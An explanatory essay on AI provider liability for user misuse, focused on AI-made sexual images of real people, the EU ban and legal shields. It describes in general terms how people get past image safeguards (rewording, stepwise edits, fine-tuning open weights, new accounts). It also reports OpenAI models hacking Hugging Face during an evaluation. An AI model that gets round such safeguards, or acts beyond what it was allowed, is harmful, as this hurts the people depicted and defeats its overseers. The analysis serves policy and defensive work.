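# Whether Technical Safeguards or Usage Policies Should Protect AI Providers from Liability for Misuse

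## When an AI provider can be liable for what a user does

Provider liability for misuse is the legal responsibility of a company that develops an AI system, or the model inside it, for harm that a user deliberately does with that system. Providers usually forbid such uses in a usage policy, the written rules that users accept along with the terms of use. Many also build technical safeguards into the model or the service to prevent, detect or stop harmful use. The most common safeguard is a filter that refuses certain requests. Courts and legislators now have to decide whether either precaution should protect the provider from liability when a user does harm anyway. The dispute became urgent in the winter of 2025–26, when users had Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexual images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign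 group, estimated that Grok made roughly three million sexualised images between late December and early January, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user*.

For example, a man might upload a photograph of a clothed colleague to an image-editing app and ask for a version in which she is naked. The app's terms forbid this, but the app makes the picture, and he sends it around the office.

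The man is the obvious person to hold liable. xAI took that view when it sued one of its own users over such images and described Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. But users can be hard to find, and few could pay large damages. xAI alleges that the user it sued opened several accounts under false names.

As many as three companies may be involved besides the user: the provider of the app, the provider of the model if the app's maker did not train its own, and a deployer. EU law defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than in a personal, non-professional activity. The man editing pictures at home is not a deployer, but his employer is one if he used a tool that it runs for its staff.

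Chains like this have already reached court. Three Tennessee teenagers allege that the app on a perpetrator's phone relied on image tools from Stability AI, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Stability AI's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the company generally does not see what users ask for. Companies disagree about who along the chain should pay. In comments collected for *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, Salesforce put the responsibility on the customer who decides how to use a general tool, while Anthropic warned that holding model developers solely responsible for all harms could hinder progress. Companies can also decide between themselves who bears the cost through an indemnity, a promise by one to cover the other's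 losses, which *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) mentions as a possible term of service. Neither an indemnity nor the app's terms would take away the claim of the woman in the photograph, because she agreed to neither.

### Five routes to the provider

**A regulator's fine.** A public authority can act without waiting for a victim to sue. One example is the EU's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material, which took effect on 2 December 2026 according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office can fine the provider of a system it supervises and withdraw or recall the system from the market. The rules also apply to providers based outside the EU if they place their systems on the EU market, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline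 Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The colleague receives none of the fine and has to seek compensation under national law. A proposed EU directive on AI liability would have adapted those national rules, but it was withdrawn. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

A judge can order a provider to change its service or close part of it. The plaintiffs in the class action against xAI and Stability AI want more effective guardrails as well as money. They also allege public nuisance, a claim that the defendant is harming the community at large, which suits a request for a general remedy. Such an order does more for future victims than for past ones, and the judge has to decide what the new guardrails must achieve.

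**Negligence.** The colleague has to prove that the provider owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable provider would have, and that this failure caused her a harm the law compensates. The duty is broad in principle, since everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. But it covers the harm from a fake nude less clearly than it covers a physical injury, because American courts have traditionally been wary of negligence claims for emotional harm alone.

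*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out a well-known test of reasonable care, while noting that scholars dispute it. The test compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution when P × L > B. In an invented example, an app without a filter would make 1,000 abusive nudes a year, and a court values each victim's loss at $10,000, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. A filter that stops 90% of these images would avoid $9 million of that loss. If the filter costs $2 million a year, counting the lawful edits that it wrongly blocks, the provider is negligent without it. A second filter that stops half of the remaining 100 images would avoid another $500,000. If it costs $3 million a year, the provider may leave it out, and the 100 victims have no claim under this test. Real cases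 lack such exact figures, and much of the dispute over safeguards is about what values to use for P and B.

The provider's best defense is usually to dispute causation. Someone else's deliberate wrong can break the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, and a provider can argue that a jailbreak, an input written to get past the safeguards, is such a wrong. Peter Henderson, a lawyer and computer scientist, anticipated this argument in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow it only for sophisticated jailbreaks, because a developer should not profit from weak safety standards. That seems right for the opening case, where the provider has little basis for the defense because the man simply asked for what he wanted.

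**Product liability** concerns the product more than the company's conduct, and in its strict form it applies however careful the maker was. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts that American jurists developed it in the mid-twentieth century, when victims had to rely on negligence, which was very hard to prove, or on warranties, which often had broad disclaimers. The colleague would allege that the app's design was defective because the provider could have designed it not to make such pictures. Ashley St. Clair, an American author, made this kind of claim in January 2026 when she sued xAI over sexual images of herself and called Grok "unreasonably dangerous as designed", according to Agarwal's *Mother of one of Elon Musk's children sues xAI over explicit images* (2026).

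Negligence and product liability both depend heavily on what the provider could foresee, and AI companies keep extensive written records. Under settled product law, a company's internal safety reports can prove that it foresaw a danger. *Operational Agency* (2026) extends this rule to the logs and risk assessments that AI systems themselves generate. VandeHei and Allen (2026) conclude in *Behind the Curtain* that the companies that warn most honestly give plaintiffs the most evidence, so the companies' lawyers will press them to write less. They also give the defence's answer, that a company that spoke openly about the dangers and worked to reduce them took more care than one that kept quiet. Any rule that rewards documentation must account for both effects.

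**Assisting a wrongdoer.** A company that knowingly assists a wrongdoer can share the wrongdoer's liability, but the knowledge requirement is hard to meet. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies were not liable for recommendation systems that had allegedly helped ISIS recruit, partly, in Henderson's account, because it was difficult to show that they knew of the specific act. A provider that serves millions of people knows that some of them will ask for nudes of colleagues, but such general knowledge is probably not enough. Its position would be far worse if the colleague had already reported this man and the provider had left his account open. Criminal law has its own rules on assistance. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) explains the risk to developers, including researchers who merely publish a model,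 when users make child sexual abuse material with their systems.

### What legal protection can look like

"Protection from liability" can refer to several different rules. To compare them, we can add some facts to the opening case. The app had a filter, which the provider had tested. The filter blocked the man's first three requests, but his fourth wording got through. The colleague now sues the provider for negligence.

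A provider has the strongest protection when it has no duty at all. The colleague's claim then fails before the judge considers the filter, so a provider without one would win just as easily. Ball points out that telephone and electricity companies have something close to this protection, and that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Ball argues that if a provider of general-purpose AI had to pay for whatever its users did, it would be paying for the harms of civilisation at large. The comparison is persuasive for a chatbot that helped a fraudster polish a letter, but less so for the opening case, because the app made the picture, whereas a phone line carries the caller's own words. American law draws a similar line in Section 230, the statute that protects online platforms from liability for what users post. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan,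 2026) notes that courts had declined to extend it to chatbots by June 2026.

A safe harbour frees a provider from liability if it meets conditions set in advance by law. Ball's own proposal is of this type. Government would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could volunteer for certification and a yearly audit. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims (civil claims for wrongful harm) over misuse by its users, but would lose that immunity if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. In the opening case, a certified provider wins even if a jury would have thought the filter poor, while an uncertified one has to fight the case on ordinary terms. The provider needs an effective filter if certification requires passing an attack test, but could win with no working filter if certification requires only a published policy and a documented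 safety programme.

An affirmative defence may have the same conditions as a safe harbour, but the provider has to raise it in court and prove that it met them. The colleague can demand the test records, bring her own expert and ask why nobody had tried the fourth wording. The provider wins outright if it proves its case, but loses the defence if its records are thin, however good the filter was. The two can overlap in practice, because a legislator can write a safe harbour that a defendant has to plead and prove in the same way. A certificate means that somebody has settled most of the facts before the lawsuit begins.

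Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the provider took reasonable care, and the colleague has to prove that it did not, perhaps with a message in which an engineer reported the fourth wording and a manager postponed the repair. Because she bears the burden of proof, the provider starts the case in a better position than it would with an affirmative defence. The protection is weaker overall, though, because she can still win with good enough evidence of carelessness, even if the provider proves compliance. Ball suggests the presumption as a fallback for the gravest harms, so that a developer would have full immunity up to, say, $500 million of property damage and only the presumption beyond that.

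In the weakest form of protection, safeguards, policies and test results only count as evidence of reasonable care, which a judge or jury weighs with everything else. Three refusals and a record of testing would help the provider in the opening case, though a jury could still decide that a filter that failed on the fourth attempt was not good enough. Industry practice matters a great deal. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes an emerging industry baseline of outside audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as a hostile user would. The provider can cite that baseline in its defense if it met it, and the colleague will cite it against the provider if it did not.

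A shield also blocks only the kinds of claim that its drafters name. Ball's would block her negligence and product claims but not claims under consumer protection statutes, so a public authority could still pursue the certified provider. Conversely, a provider that satisfies the regulator under the EU ban has no automatic defense to a private claim. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the CLAIM Act, proposed by US congresswoman Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

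### Misuse and harm that an agent causes by itself

All of this assumes that a person chose to cause the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during an evaluation its models had broken into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, though no person had chosen that harm (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). According to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026), OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

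Such harm is not misuse, because a usage policy binds users and no user broke it. Ball's safe harbour also excludes it, so a developer whose model escaped from a test and defrauded strangers would remain fully liable. Whether someone has misused an AI agent depends on what they wanted, not on how many steps the software took. The man misuses an agent if he tells it to find photographs of his colleague and undress her in them, even if the agent does all the work, but not if he asks for a birthday card and the agent undresses her unprompted. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to the phrase "rogue agent" because it draws attention away from the test environment that a company designed and from its managers' decisions. A provider that blames a user for its own system's conduct would similarly draw attention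 away from its own choices.

### Three positions

There are three main views of what should protect a provider from liability for misuse in the strict sense. The first is that the law should protect a provider that can show its technical safeguards work. The second is that it should protect a provider that publishes clear rules and can document a programme for following them. The third is that no provider should have special protection, and that safeguards and policies should count only as evidence under ordinary law.

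Their supporters part on five points:

- whether safeguards hold up against people who set out to defeat them
- whether a regulator can measure that
- what courts have so far accepted as a defence
- what product law already demands of a maker
- what strict duties would cost lawful users and the developers of open-weight models

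## How technical safeguards differ from usage policies

A technical safeguard limits what people can get out of an AI system, while a usage policy sets rules for how they may use it. Suppose the man from the opening case uploads his colleague's photograph to a service that has every common safeguard and asks for a nude image of her.

### The technical layers

Developers can remove harmful pictures from a model's training data so that it never learns to make similar ones. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), OpenAI gives this reason for removing child sexual abuse material. A model trained on few pictures of naked bodies will usually draw them badly. But it still learns about bodies from swimwear, paintings and medical pictures, and a developer can't remove all of those without ruining the model for ordinary work. Users can also fine-tune an open-weight model, training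 it a little further on their own pictures, to put back what the developer took out. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) analysed 24,105 items of AI nudification content posted on a 4chan board over 41 days and found that open-source models with weak guardrails dominated production, helped by a large stock of fine-tuned models and accessible tutorials. For the man's request, this safeguard may make the picture worse, but it probably won't prevent it.

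Next, the developer trains the model to refuse. A common method is to have people rate the model's answers and then adjust the model towards the ones they prefer. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, notes that many developers use this training partly to make breaches of their own policies less likely. The model learns a tendency to refuse, which the right wording can overcome. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, call such safeguards "extremely brittle" and cite research in which people got past them by putting a request in the past tense or by arguing with the model. The models in those experiments are now old. In our example, the man's blunt first request fails at this stage, so he asks for something milder, a beach photo.

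The milder request goes to a classifier, a separate model that labels a request or an output as allowed or forbidden. An input classifier checks the request before the system generates an image. It has to check the text and the photograph together, because a picture of a clothed woman is harmless and "make the dress transparent" could refer to a fashion sketch. OpenAI describes a combined check of this kind in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. People typically get past such a classifier by asking in small steps. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexual images that Grok made of real people on X, found that much of the abuse worked through successive edits instead of direct requests for nudity. If the man asks for a swimsuit, then a smaller one, then wet fabric, each request may pass when checked alone. The study concludes that safeguards need to check the whole conversation.

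A classifier can't determine from a photograph whether the person in it consented to a sexual edit. The provider can block all sexual edits of people who look real, which also stops some lawful requests, or allow some of these edits and accept that a few will be abusive.

An output classifier examines the finished picture before the user sees it. For this request it is probably the most useful layer, since it can detect nudity however the prompt was worded. OpenAI tested its whole system with prompts written to produce forbidden images. In the sexual category, the larger of its two models produced a harmless image for 10.4% of prompts and the filters blocked 89.1%, which left 0.52% that would have reached the user. For violence and gore, 83.1% of prompts ended in a harmless image and the filters blocked 16.3%. The sexual category therefore depended far more on the filters, and without them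 the model would probably be much more dangerous in that category. Output classifiers have the most trouble with borderline pictures. A picture of a woman in a bikini may be a holiday photo or harassment, depending on who made it and why.

Providers also check files against lists of known illegal images by computing a hash, a short code that identifies the file, and looking for a match. This takes little computation and makes few mistakes, but it detects only images that are already on a list. Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such material, in the first half of 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for new material produced 2,018. The picture of the colleague is new, so no list contains it. A hash could help her only later, if she reported the picture and the provider used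 its hash to catch further uploads.

Rate limits cap how many requests an account can make in a given time. They make sense against mass abuse like the Grok episode, where the number of images was a large part of the harm. They do little to stop someone who wants a single image, though a strict limit would slow their search for a prompt that works. People can also get around a limit by opening more accounts, as xAI alleges one of its users did.

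The last layer monitors the account over time. Three refused requests about the same photograph are much more suspicious together than separately, and a system that tracks them can stop the fourth. Anthropic describes escalating responses to attempts to sexualise children, from warnings and changes to the prompt to account restrictions and bans. At OpenAI, human experts review a case only after a classifier has flagged it. Account-level detection often comes too late for the first victim, because the pattern takes time to appear. It also affects everyone else because, as Henderson and Lemley point out, monitoring means examining material that may be confidential.

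This assumes that the man uses the provider's own service. If he downloads an open-weight model, the only safeguards that come with it are the filtering of its training data and the refusal training. The input and output classifiers are separate programs that he can leave out, and the provider has no account to monitor. The refusal training is also fragile once he has the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Henderson and Lemley cite an experiment in which researchers disabled a model's guardrails by removing three percent of its weights.

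### The text of the policy and the user's consent

A usage policy starts as a list of prohibitions. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers in early 2024, coded every line, and found 127 distinct prohibited uses. Anthropic listed 69 of them, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates listed six. Misinformation was among the most common, explicitly banned in 26 policies, and 21 explicitly covered harm to children. These policies have changed since, but the study shows how much freedom developers have in writing them. Some broadly banned sexual content, whereas Meta and Mistral banned only content related to prostitution or sexual violence. The man's request might therefore have broken one company's specific rules and not another's. All 30 policies prohibited illegal content, but that clause applies only where the law already forbids what he did.

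A developer that prohibits more uses doesn't necessarily control use more strictly. Developers of open-weight models prohibited 24.5 uses on average, compared with 20 for developers of closed models. Klyman suggests, as one of several explanations, that a developer loses little by banning a use if it can't enforce the ban.

The list binds the man only if he accepted it. Henderson and Lemley, drawing on a recent appeals court ruling, explain that American courts enforce terms that a user must click to accept, but not terms that a company merely posts somewhere on its site. A notice near the sign-in button saying that use is subject to the terms falls somewhere in between. Most large AI companies can meet this low standard, and many already do. The gaps are mostly in open-weight models, because other people upload copies without the licence or offer the model through a page that shows no terms,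 so a man who finds the model there hasn't agreed to anything.

### Disclaimers, caps and indemnities

A usage policy is usually part of a larger contract, much of which protects the provider from its own customers. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* compared the terms that five developers offered to businesses. All five supplied their services "as is", disclaimed warranties of quality and accuracy, and excluded most kinds of damages. Most also capped their liability at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid. Anthropic's indemnity was the broadest, requiring a business that used its models to cover Anthropic against essentially any claim connected with that use, even if the business had broken no rule.

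Consumer terms were similar two years later. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat as of November 2025. Two people coded each service's documents using 59 questions, and an adjudicator with experience of legal terms settled their disagreements. All six services made users liable for both inputs and outputs, especially if a third party complained, and accepted no liability for either. None explained how users could control the outputs.

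Pandit and colleagues argue that such terms may be unfair under EU consumer law, which treats a term as unfair if it breaches good faith and creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. They reason that an output depends on the model and the provider's hidden instructions as well as the user's words, yet the user can change only the words. The argument is strong for someone who asks for a logo and unknowingly gets a copy of a protected one, but much weaker for the man with the photograph, who got exactly what he asked for. Courts don't have to accept the argument, but it shows that a provider can't count on being able to enforce all of its terms, even against the people who agreed to them.

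### Detecting breaches and suspending accounts

A provider has to notice a breach before it can act on it. All six services in the study by Pandit and colleagues mention automated filtering or detection in their terms, but none describes the methods. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two sources of information, the company's own detection systems and reports from users. The colleague may struggle to make a report because she may not know which service made the picture. OpenAI embeds an invisible watermark and a record of origin in its images, which could help her trace a picture to the company.

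The usual penalty for breaching a usage policy is suspension or loss of the account. All six services reserve the right to impose either, but none specifies which breaches lead to which penalty. Klyman found in 2024 that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies, though some now publish figures twice a year. The table combines counts from Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026) with the company's counts for the second half of 2025, which No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources* reproduces.

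| Period | Accounts Anthropic banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but this doesn't establish that misuse rose as much. Anthropic may have had more users, better detection or broader rules, and it doesn't break the bans down by reason. Some people may have been banned only for using Claude from an unsupported region, which also breaches its policies. The figures do show that Anthropic enforces its terms on a large scale and that it sometimes makes mistakes, or at least decisions it later reverses. The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled.

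Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In 560 of them, people had used AI for tasks related to writing malware, according to AI Brief's *Anthropic maps AI-enabled cyber abuse across 832 banned accounts* (2026). These users had received some help before Anthropic banned them.

OpenAI's reports to NCMEC have grown even faster than Anthropic's bans. OpenAI filed 947 in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to TechStory, and its *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026. OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one file, so these figures don't show how many people offended. Anthropic filed about an eighth as many reports in the same period, but this doesn't mean OpenAI has a worse problem, because a company will also have more to report if it has more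 users, offers a service that makes images, or looks harder.

Banned users can also come back by opening new accounts. OpenAI acknowledges that some do, and has investigators who look for them. The man in our example might need only another email address to open a new account.

### Lawsuits against users

The heaviest penalty in the contract is a lawsuit, but until recently it was largely theoretical. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025, no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of its terms, although users were openly making intimate images with models whose licences forbade it. The authorities had acted instead. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney used California's unfair competition law to sue the owners of websites that made such images with modified open models. xAI has since sued one of its own users, but one case is little evidence of how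 often a provider would win.

Henderson and Lemley think many AI terms of use would be hard to enforce in the United States. They start from the view that providers probably own no copyright in their models' outputs or weights. A software company can usually threaten to withdraw a copyright licence from anyone who breaks its terms, but an AI provider without a copyright to license is left with a claim for breach of contract.

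A provider that sues for breach of its usage policy may lose because federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, a doctrine called pre-emption. The lyrics site Genius, which didn't own the lyrics it published, sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim because it was really about copying. An AI provider that forbids people to copy its outputs is in much the same position. Other appeals courts follow a 1996 ruling under which a contract claim nearly always survives, so the outcome depends partly on where the provider sues.

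A ban on using AI to undress real people in images is more likely to hold up in court. It protects privacy and a person's likeness, which have little to do with copying, and Henderson and Lemley expect narrow terms of this kind to fare best. But they don't want the law to rely on such terms, because a company decides which ones to enforce and may have more reason to pursue a competitor than a man who harassed a colleague. They would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid. That seems better for intimate images, because the person harmed has no say in whether the provider sues.

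Computer-crime law offers providers little protection when users break usage policies. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that a person with lawful access to a computer system doesn't commit the federal offence of exceeding that access just by breaking the rules on its use. Henderson and Lemley conclude that persuading a model to give a forbidden answer would be hard to call hacking.

### What a contract cannot do

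None of these terms limits the colleague's claim, because she never agreed to them. If she sues the provider and a court awards her $50,000, the provider owes her the full amount, because the $200 cap on its liability applies only to claims by the man. The provider can then seek reimbursement from him under the indemnity, but if he has only $5,000, it bears the other $45,000.

The terms also don't bind people in the office who forward the picture after he sends it to them, because they have no agreement with the provider. The colleague in the picture would probably struggle to enforce the terms herself, since courts let outsiders enforce a contract only in limited circumstances. But a policy that forbids nude edits could help her prove that the provider foresaw them, as an internal safety report could.

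Usage policies are still useful. Klyman observes that most users aren't bad actors and may follow a policy that nobody enforces, and that companies are likely to comply to avoid legal risk. An employer that runs an image tool for its staff will probably read the terms and pass them on. Policies have the least influence on people like the man in our example, who intend to break them.

### Five points of comparison

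| | Technical safeguard | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Mostly before the user receives the output | Mostly after a breach, apart from deterrence |
| Whether anyone can measure it | Testers can attack it and count the failures | Auditors can check the text and count bans, but not the breaches nobody noticed |
| What evasion costs | Time and skill, or a different model | Nothing at first, then the risk of a ban or a lawsuit |
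| Whom it binds | Everyone who uses the protected service | Only people who accepted the terms |
| How it fails | It lets harmful requests through or blocks lawful ones | Users ignore it, or the provider doesn't enforce it |

The difference in measurement matters most for liability. If a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to an image service and receives five forbidden pictures, the bypass rate in that test is 0.5%. Policies have no comparable number. A provider that issues a million bans might be catching nearly every offender or only one in ten, and nobody can tell which without knowing how many breaches it missed. But a bypass rate describes only the test that produced it, so it doesn't cover new kinds of requests that users invent later. OpenAI notes that its results apply to a fixed set of prompts and to the particular models and safeguards it tested, and that the automated labels may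 contain errors.

Technical safeguards and usage policies also fail on different scales. If a user finds a wording that defeats a filter, he can post it online, and thousands of people can use it until the provider fixes the filter. A policy breach involves only the person who commits it. However, the provider can fix a filter for everyone at once, while it has to enforce a policy one account at a time.

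A filter that takes a determined user an hour to defeat may still stop most people, because few will spend that long on it. But the same filter prevents almost no harm if a man who wants a harmful picture of a colleague can get it from another service in a minute. The provider has then protected itself better than the colleague, which is a reason to judge a safeguard by the harm it prevents as well as by how often it fails.

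### Where safeguards and policies overlap

Many measures combine a usage policy with a technical safeguard. OpenAI's written policy bans sexualising children, and the company enforces it by checking uploads against hashes of known material, running a classifier for new material, reporting what it finds to NCMEC and closing the account. The company would rarely learn of a breach without the detection system, and the written rule gives it a stronger basis for banning the people it catches.

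A filter can also depend on a written rule. Before a request reaches the image generator, OpenAI has a language model check it against the company's policies. Someone has to define a forbidden picture before anyone can build that check, train a classifier or calculate a bypass rate. A provider could therefore lower its measured bypass rate by narrowing the rule. If its policy covers nudity but not transparent clothing, the filter can pass every test and still allow the colleague's picture. Anthropic revises its usage policy and classifiers in light of how people use its models, which is good practice, but a test result can go out of date when the rule changes.

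Legislators also combine technical safeguards with usage policies. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers to put a hidden label in AI-generated content, which is a technical measure. As Henderson and Lemley describe, the Act also requires providers to bind licensees by contract to keep the label working, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has disabled it.

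In practice, a court or regulator can classify a measure by asking what happens when a user ignores the rule. When OpenAI's child-safety system matches a known illegal file, the company closes the account. With some other rules, nothing happens. Henderson and Lemley found that models readily answered medical, financial and legal questions even though their providers had banned using them for professional advice.

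## The case for protecting providers whose technical safeguards work

Even a good filter lets some harmful requests through, so some people will still be harmed by misuse of a provider's system. Supporters of legal protection for providers with good filters argue that no company can do better. If the law punishes every bypass, it treats a provider that spent millions on safeguards like one that spent nothing. Protecting providers whose safeguards work gives companies a reason to pay for them.

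While the EU was drafting its ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material, the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch supported the ban but wanted it to cover only systems without adequate safeguards. In the organisation's *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argue that nobody can guarantee a safeguard will hold, because users look for ways around it and discuss them in forums. They conclude that a provider liable for every conceivable use would be liable for uses it couldn't have prevented. They admit that even a temporary bypass can significantly harm the people depicted, but they would still not ban a system whose safeguards take considerable effort to bypass.

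To qualify for the protection they propose, providers would have to make their safeguards as strict as possible, both in the model and in the prompts it accepts, and keep testing them. Providers would also have to act when misuse occurs and let users report weaknesses. If someone else strips the safeguards from a model and builds an app on it, that person should be liable instead of the model's provider.

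Supporters also prefer safeguards because they act before anyone makes a picture. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures and similar material. The sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in deepfake pornography or otherwise associated them with it. That count includes people whose names appeared only in old search results, and only eight had manipulated sexual images online at the time. The audit still supports the point about timing, because EU rules until then mostly relied on victims to find and report such images.

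The argument about incentives is stronger for bans and fines than for damages. Suppose that two apps each receive 1,000 requests a year for nude pictures of real people, and that the careful app lets through 10 and the careless one 900. If every victim can recover $10,000, the careful provider pays $100,000 and the careless one $9 million, so liability for every bypass would still reward the better filter. A ban that a single picture could trigger would remove both apps from the market, and the careful provider would gain nothing from its better filter.

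However, damages for every bypass penalise popularity. If the careful app received a million attempts, the same 1% failure rate would produce 10,000 pictures and a bill of $100 million. That is more than ten times what the careless provider pays, even though that provider's filter fails 90 times as often.

### From proposal to law

Spain proposed the ban during negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant mainly to simplify the EU's AI Act. In their comments in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), other governments worried more about timing and wording than about the aim. Belgium backed the aim but didn't want it to delay the package, and Finland opposed adding new prohibitions because they might delay it. Ireland asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU law.

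The Council, which represents the governments, adopted its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament followed about two weeks later. According to Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus Update* (2026), Parliament's draft banned any AI system that makes realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without consent, but exempted developers and users who had put effective safety measures in place. The Council's draft extended the ban to systems that can generate child sexual abuse material.

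The final text covers both kinds of material, but it treats safeguards differently from Parliament's draft. Lawmakers replaced "effective" with "reasonable and adequate", which leaves room to consider what a measure costs and whether it suits the system. They also made the lack of safeguards part of the prohibition itself, whereas Parliament had made their presence grounds for an exemption. This second change probably helps providers in a dispute, because an authority that alleges a breach would normally have to show that the safeguards were inadequate, whereas a company that claims an exemption would normally have to show that it qualifies.

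Parliament gave its final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Members voted on the whole package, so the result doesn't measure support for the ban alone.

### The elements of the ban

The ban covers realistic images, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaging in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A picture of an adult in a bikini is not covered if no intimate parts are visible. Many of the pictures that users made with Grok may therefore have been abusive but not of the kind that providers must now prevent.

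Article 5(1a) of the EU's AI Act applies its ban to providers in only two cases. In the first, the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. In the second, the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that people can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

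The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. An app advertised as undressing people in photographs therefore has that intended purpose, regardless of its terms of use. Such an app can be lawful only if the people in the pictures consent. Under Recital 12, an explanatory paragraph before the Act's articles, the provider should collect this consent reliably and be able to demonstrate it. An app for adult performers might do this by checking their identity and recording their agreement to each picture. A tick box isn't enough, because it is ticked by the user rather than the person in the photograph.

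A general image editor belongs to the second case. After the Grok episode, its provider can hardly argue that it didn't foresee nude edits, but it has more room to dispute whether they are reproducible. Image generators work partly at random, so the same wording can produce a nude on one attempt and a clothed figure on the next. The provider could call the picture a fluke if the man's fourth wording in the opening case worked once and never again, but if it works one time in five, anyone can get a nude within a few tries. The regulation doesn't specify a frequency, so an authority will have to choose one.

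The condition about technical modification distinguishes people who use a system from people who alter it. Rewording a prompt does not alter the system, so the provider has to prepare for users who try different wording. Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, explains that anyone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model is responsible for the altered version, as AlgorithmWatch had asked.

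A provider must also be able to correct misuse that it observes or that people report. An app that complies at launch can therefore fall under the ban later if the provider ignores reports of a bypass. Recital 12 ties the duty to what is reasonable for the system, including how the provider distributes it. A company that runs a web service can repair it for everyone, but a provider can't repair copies that people have downloaded. The regulation sets no deadline for repairs. Shultz and colleagues criticise a similar gap in the EU's rules on removing intimate images from platforms. The United States and the United Kingdom now allow 48 hours for removal.

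The ban also forbids deployers from using an AI system to make such material. This part doesn't cover a private user like the man in the opening case, and punishing him is a matter for criminal law. The ban applies to his picture only through the provider, so the quality of the provider's safeguards matters even more.

### Which safeguards are adequate

Recital 12 gives examples of measures that a provider could use:

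- cleaning the training data
- training the model to refuse
- safe prompt design and controls on outputs
- guardrails that check prompts while the system runs
- classifiers and filters
- usage restrictions
- systems that detect abuse
- a channel for reports, with a duty to act on them

A provider doesn't have to adopt all of these measures, and adopting them all wouldn't be enough if they worked badly. The recital requires measures to be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material, taking into account known and foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways around the safeguards.

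Each half of this test makes up for a weakness in the other. If every company had a poor filter, a provider could match the state of the art and still protect nobody, but it couldn't demonstrate a sufficient reduction. A provider whose filter halved the number of abusive pictures would fall short of the state of the art if its competitors stopped 99% of them. As the state of the art improves, the same filter may be adequate in 2026 and inadequate in 2028.

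The word "demonstrably" favours providers that test their safeguards and keep the results. An authority may have to prove the breach, but a provider without test results will struggle to rebut the authority's case.

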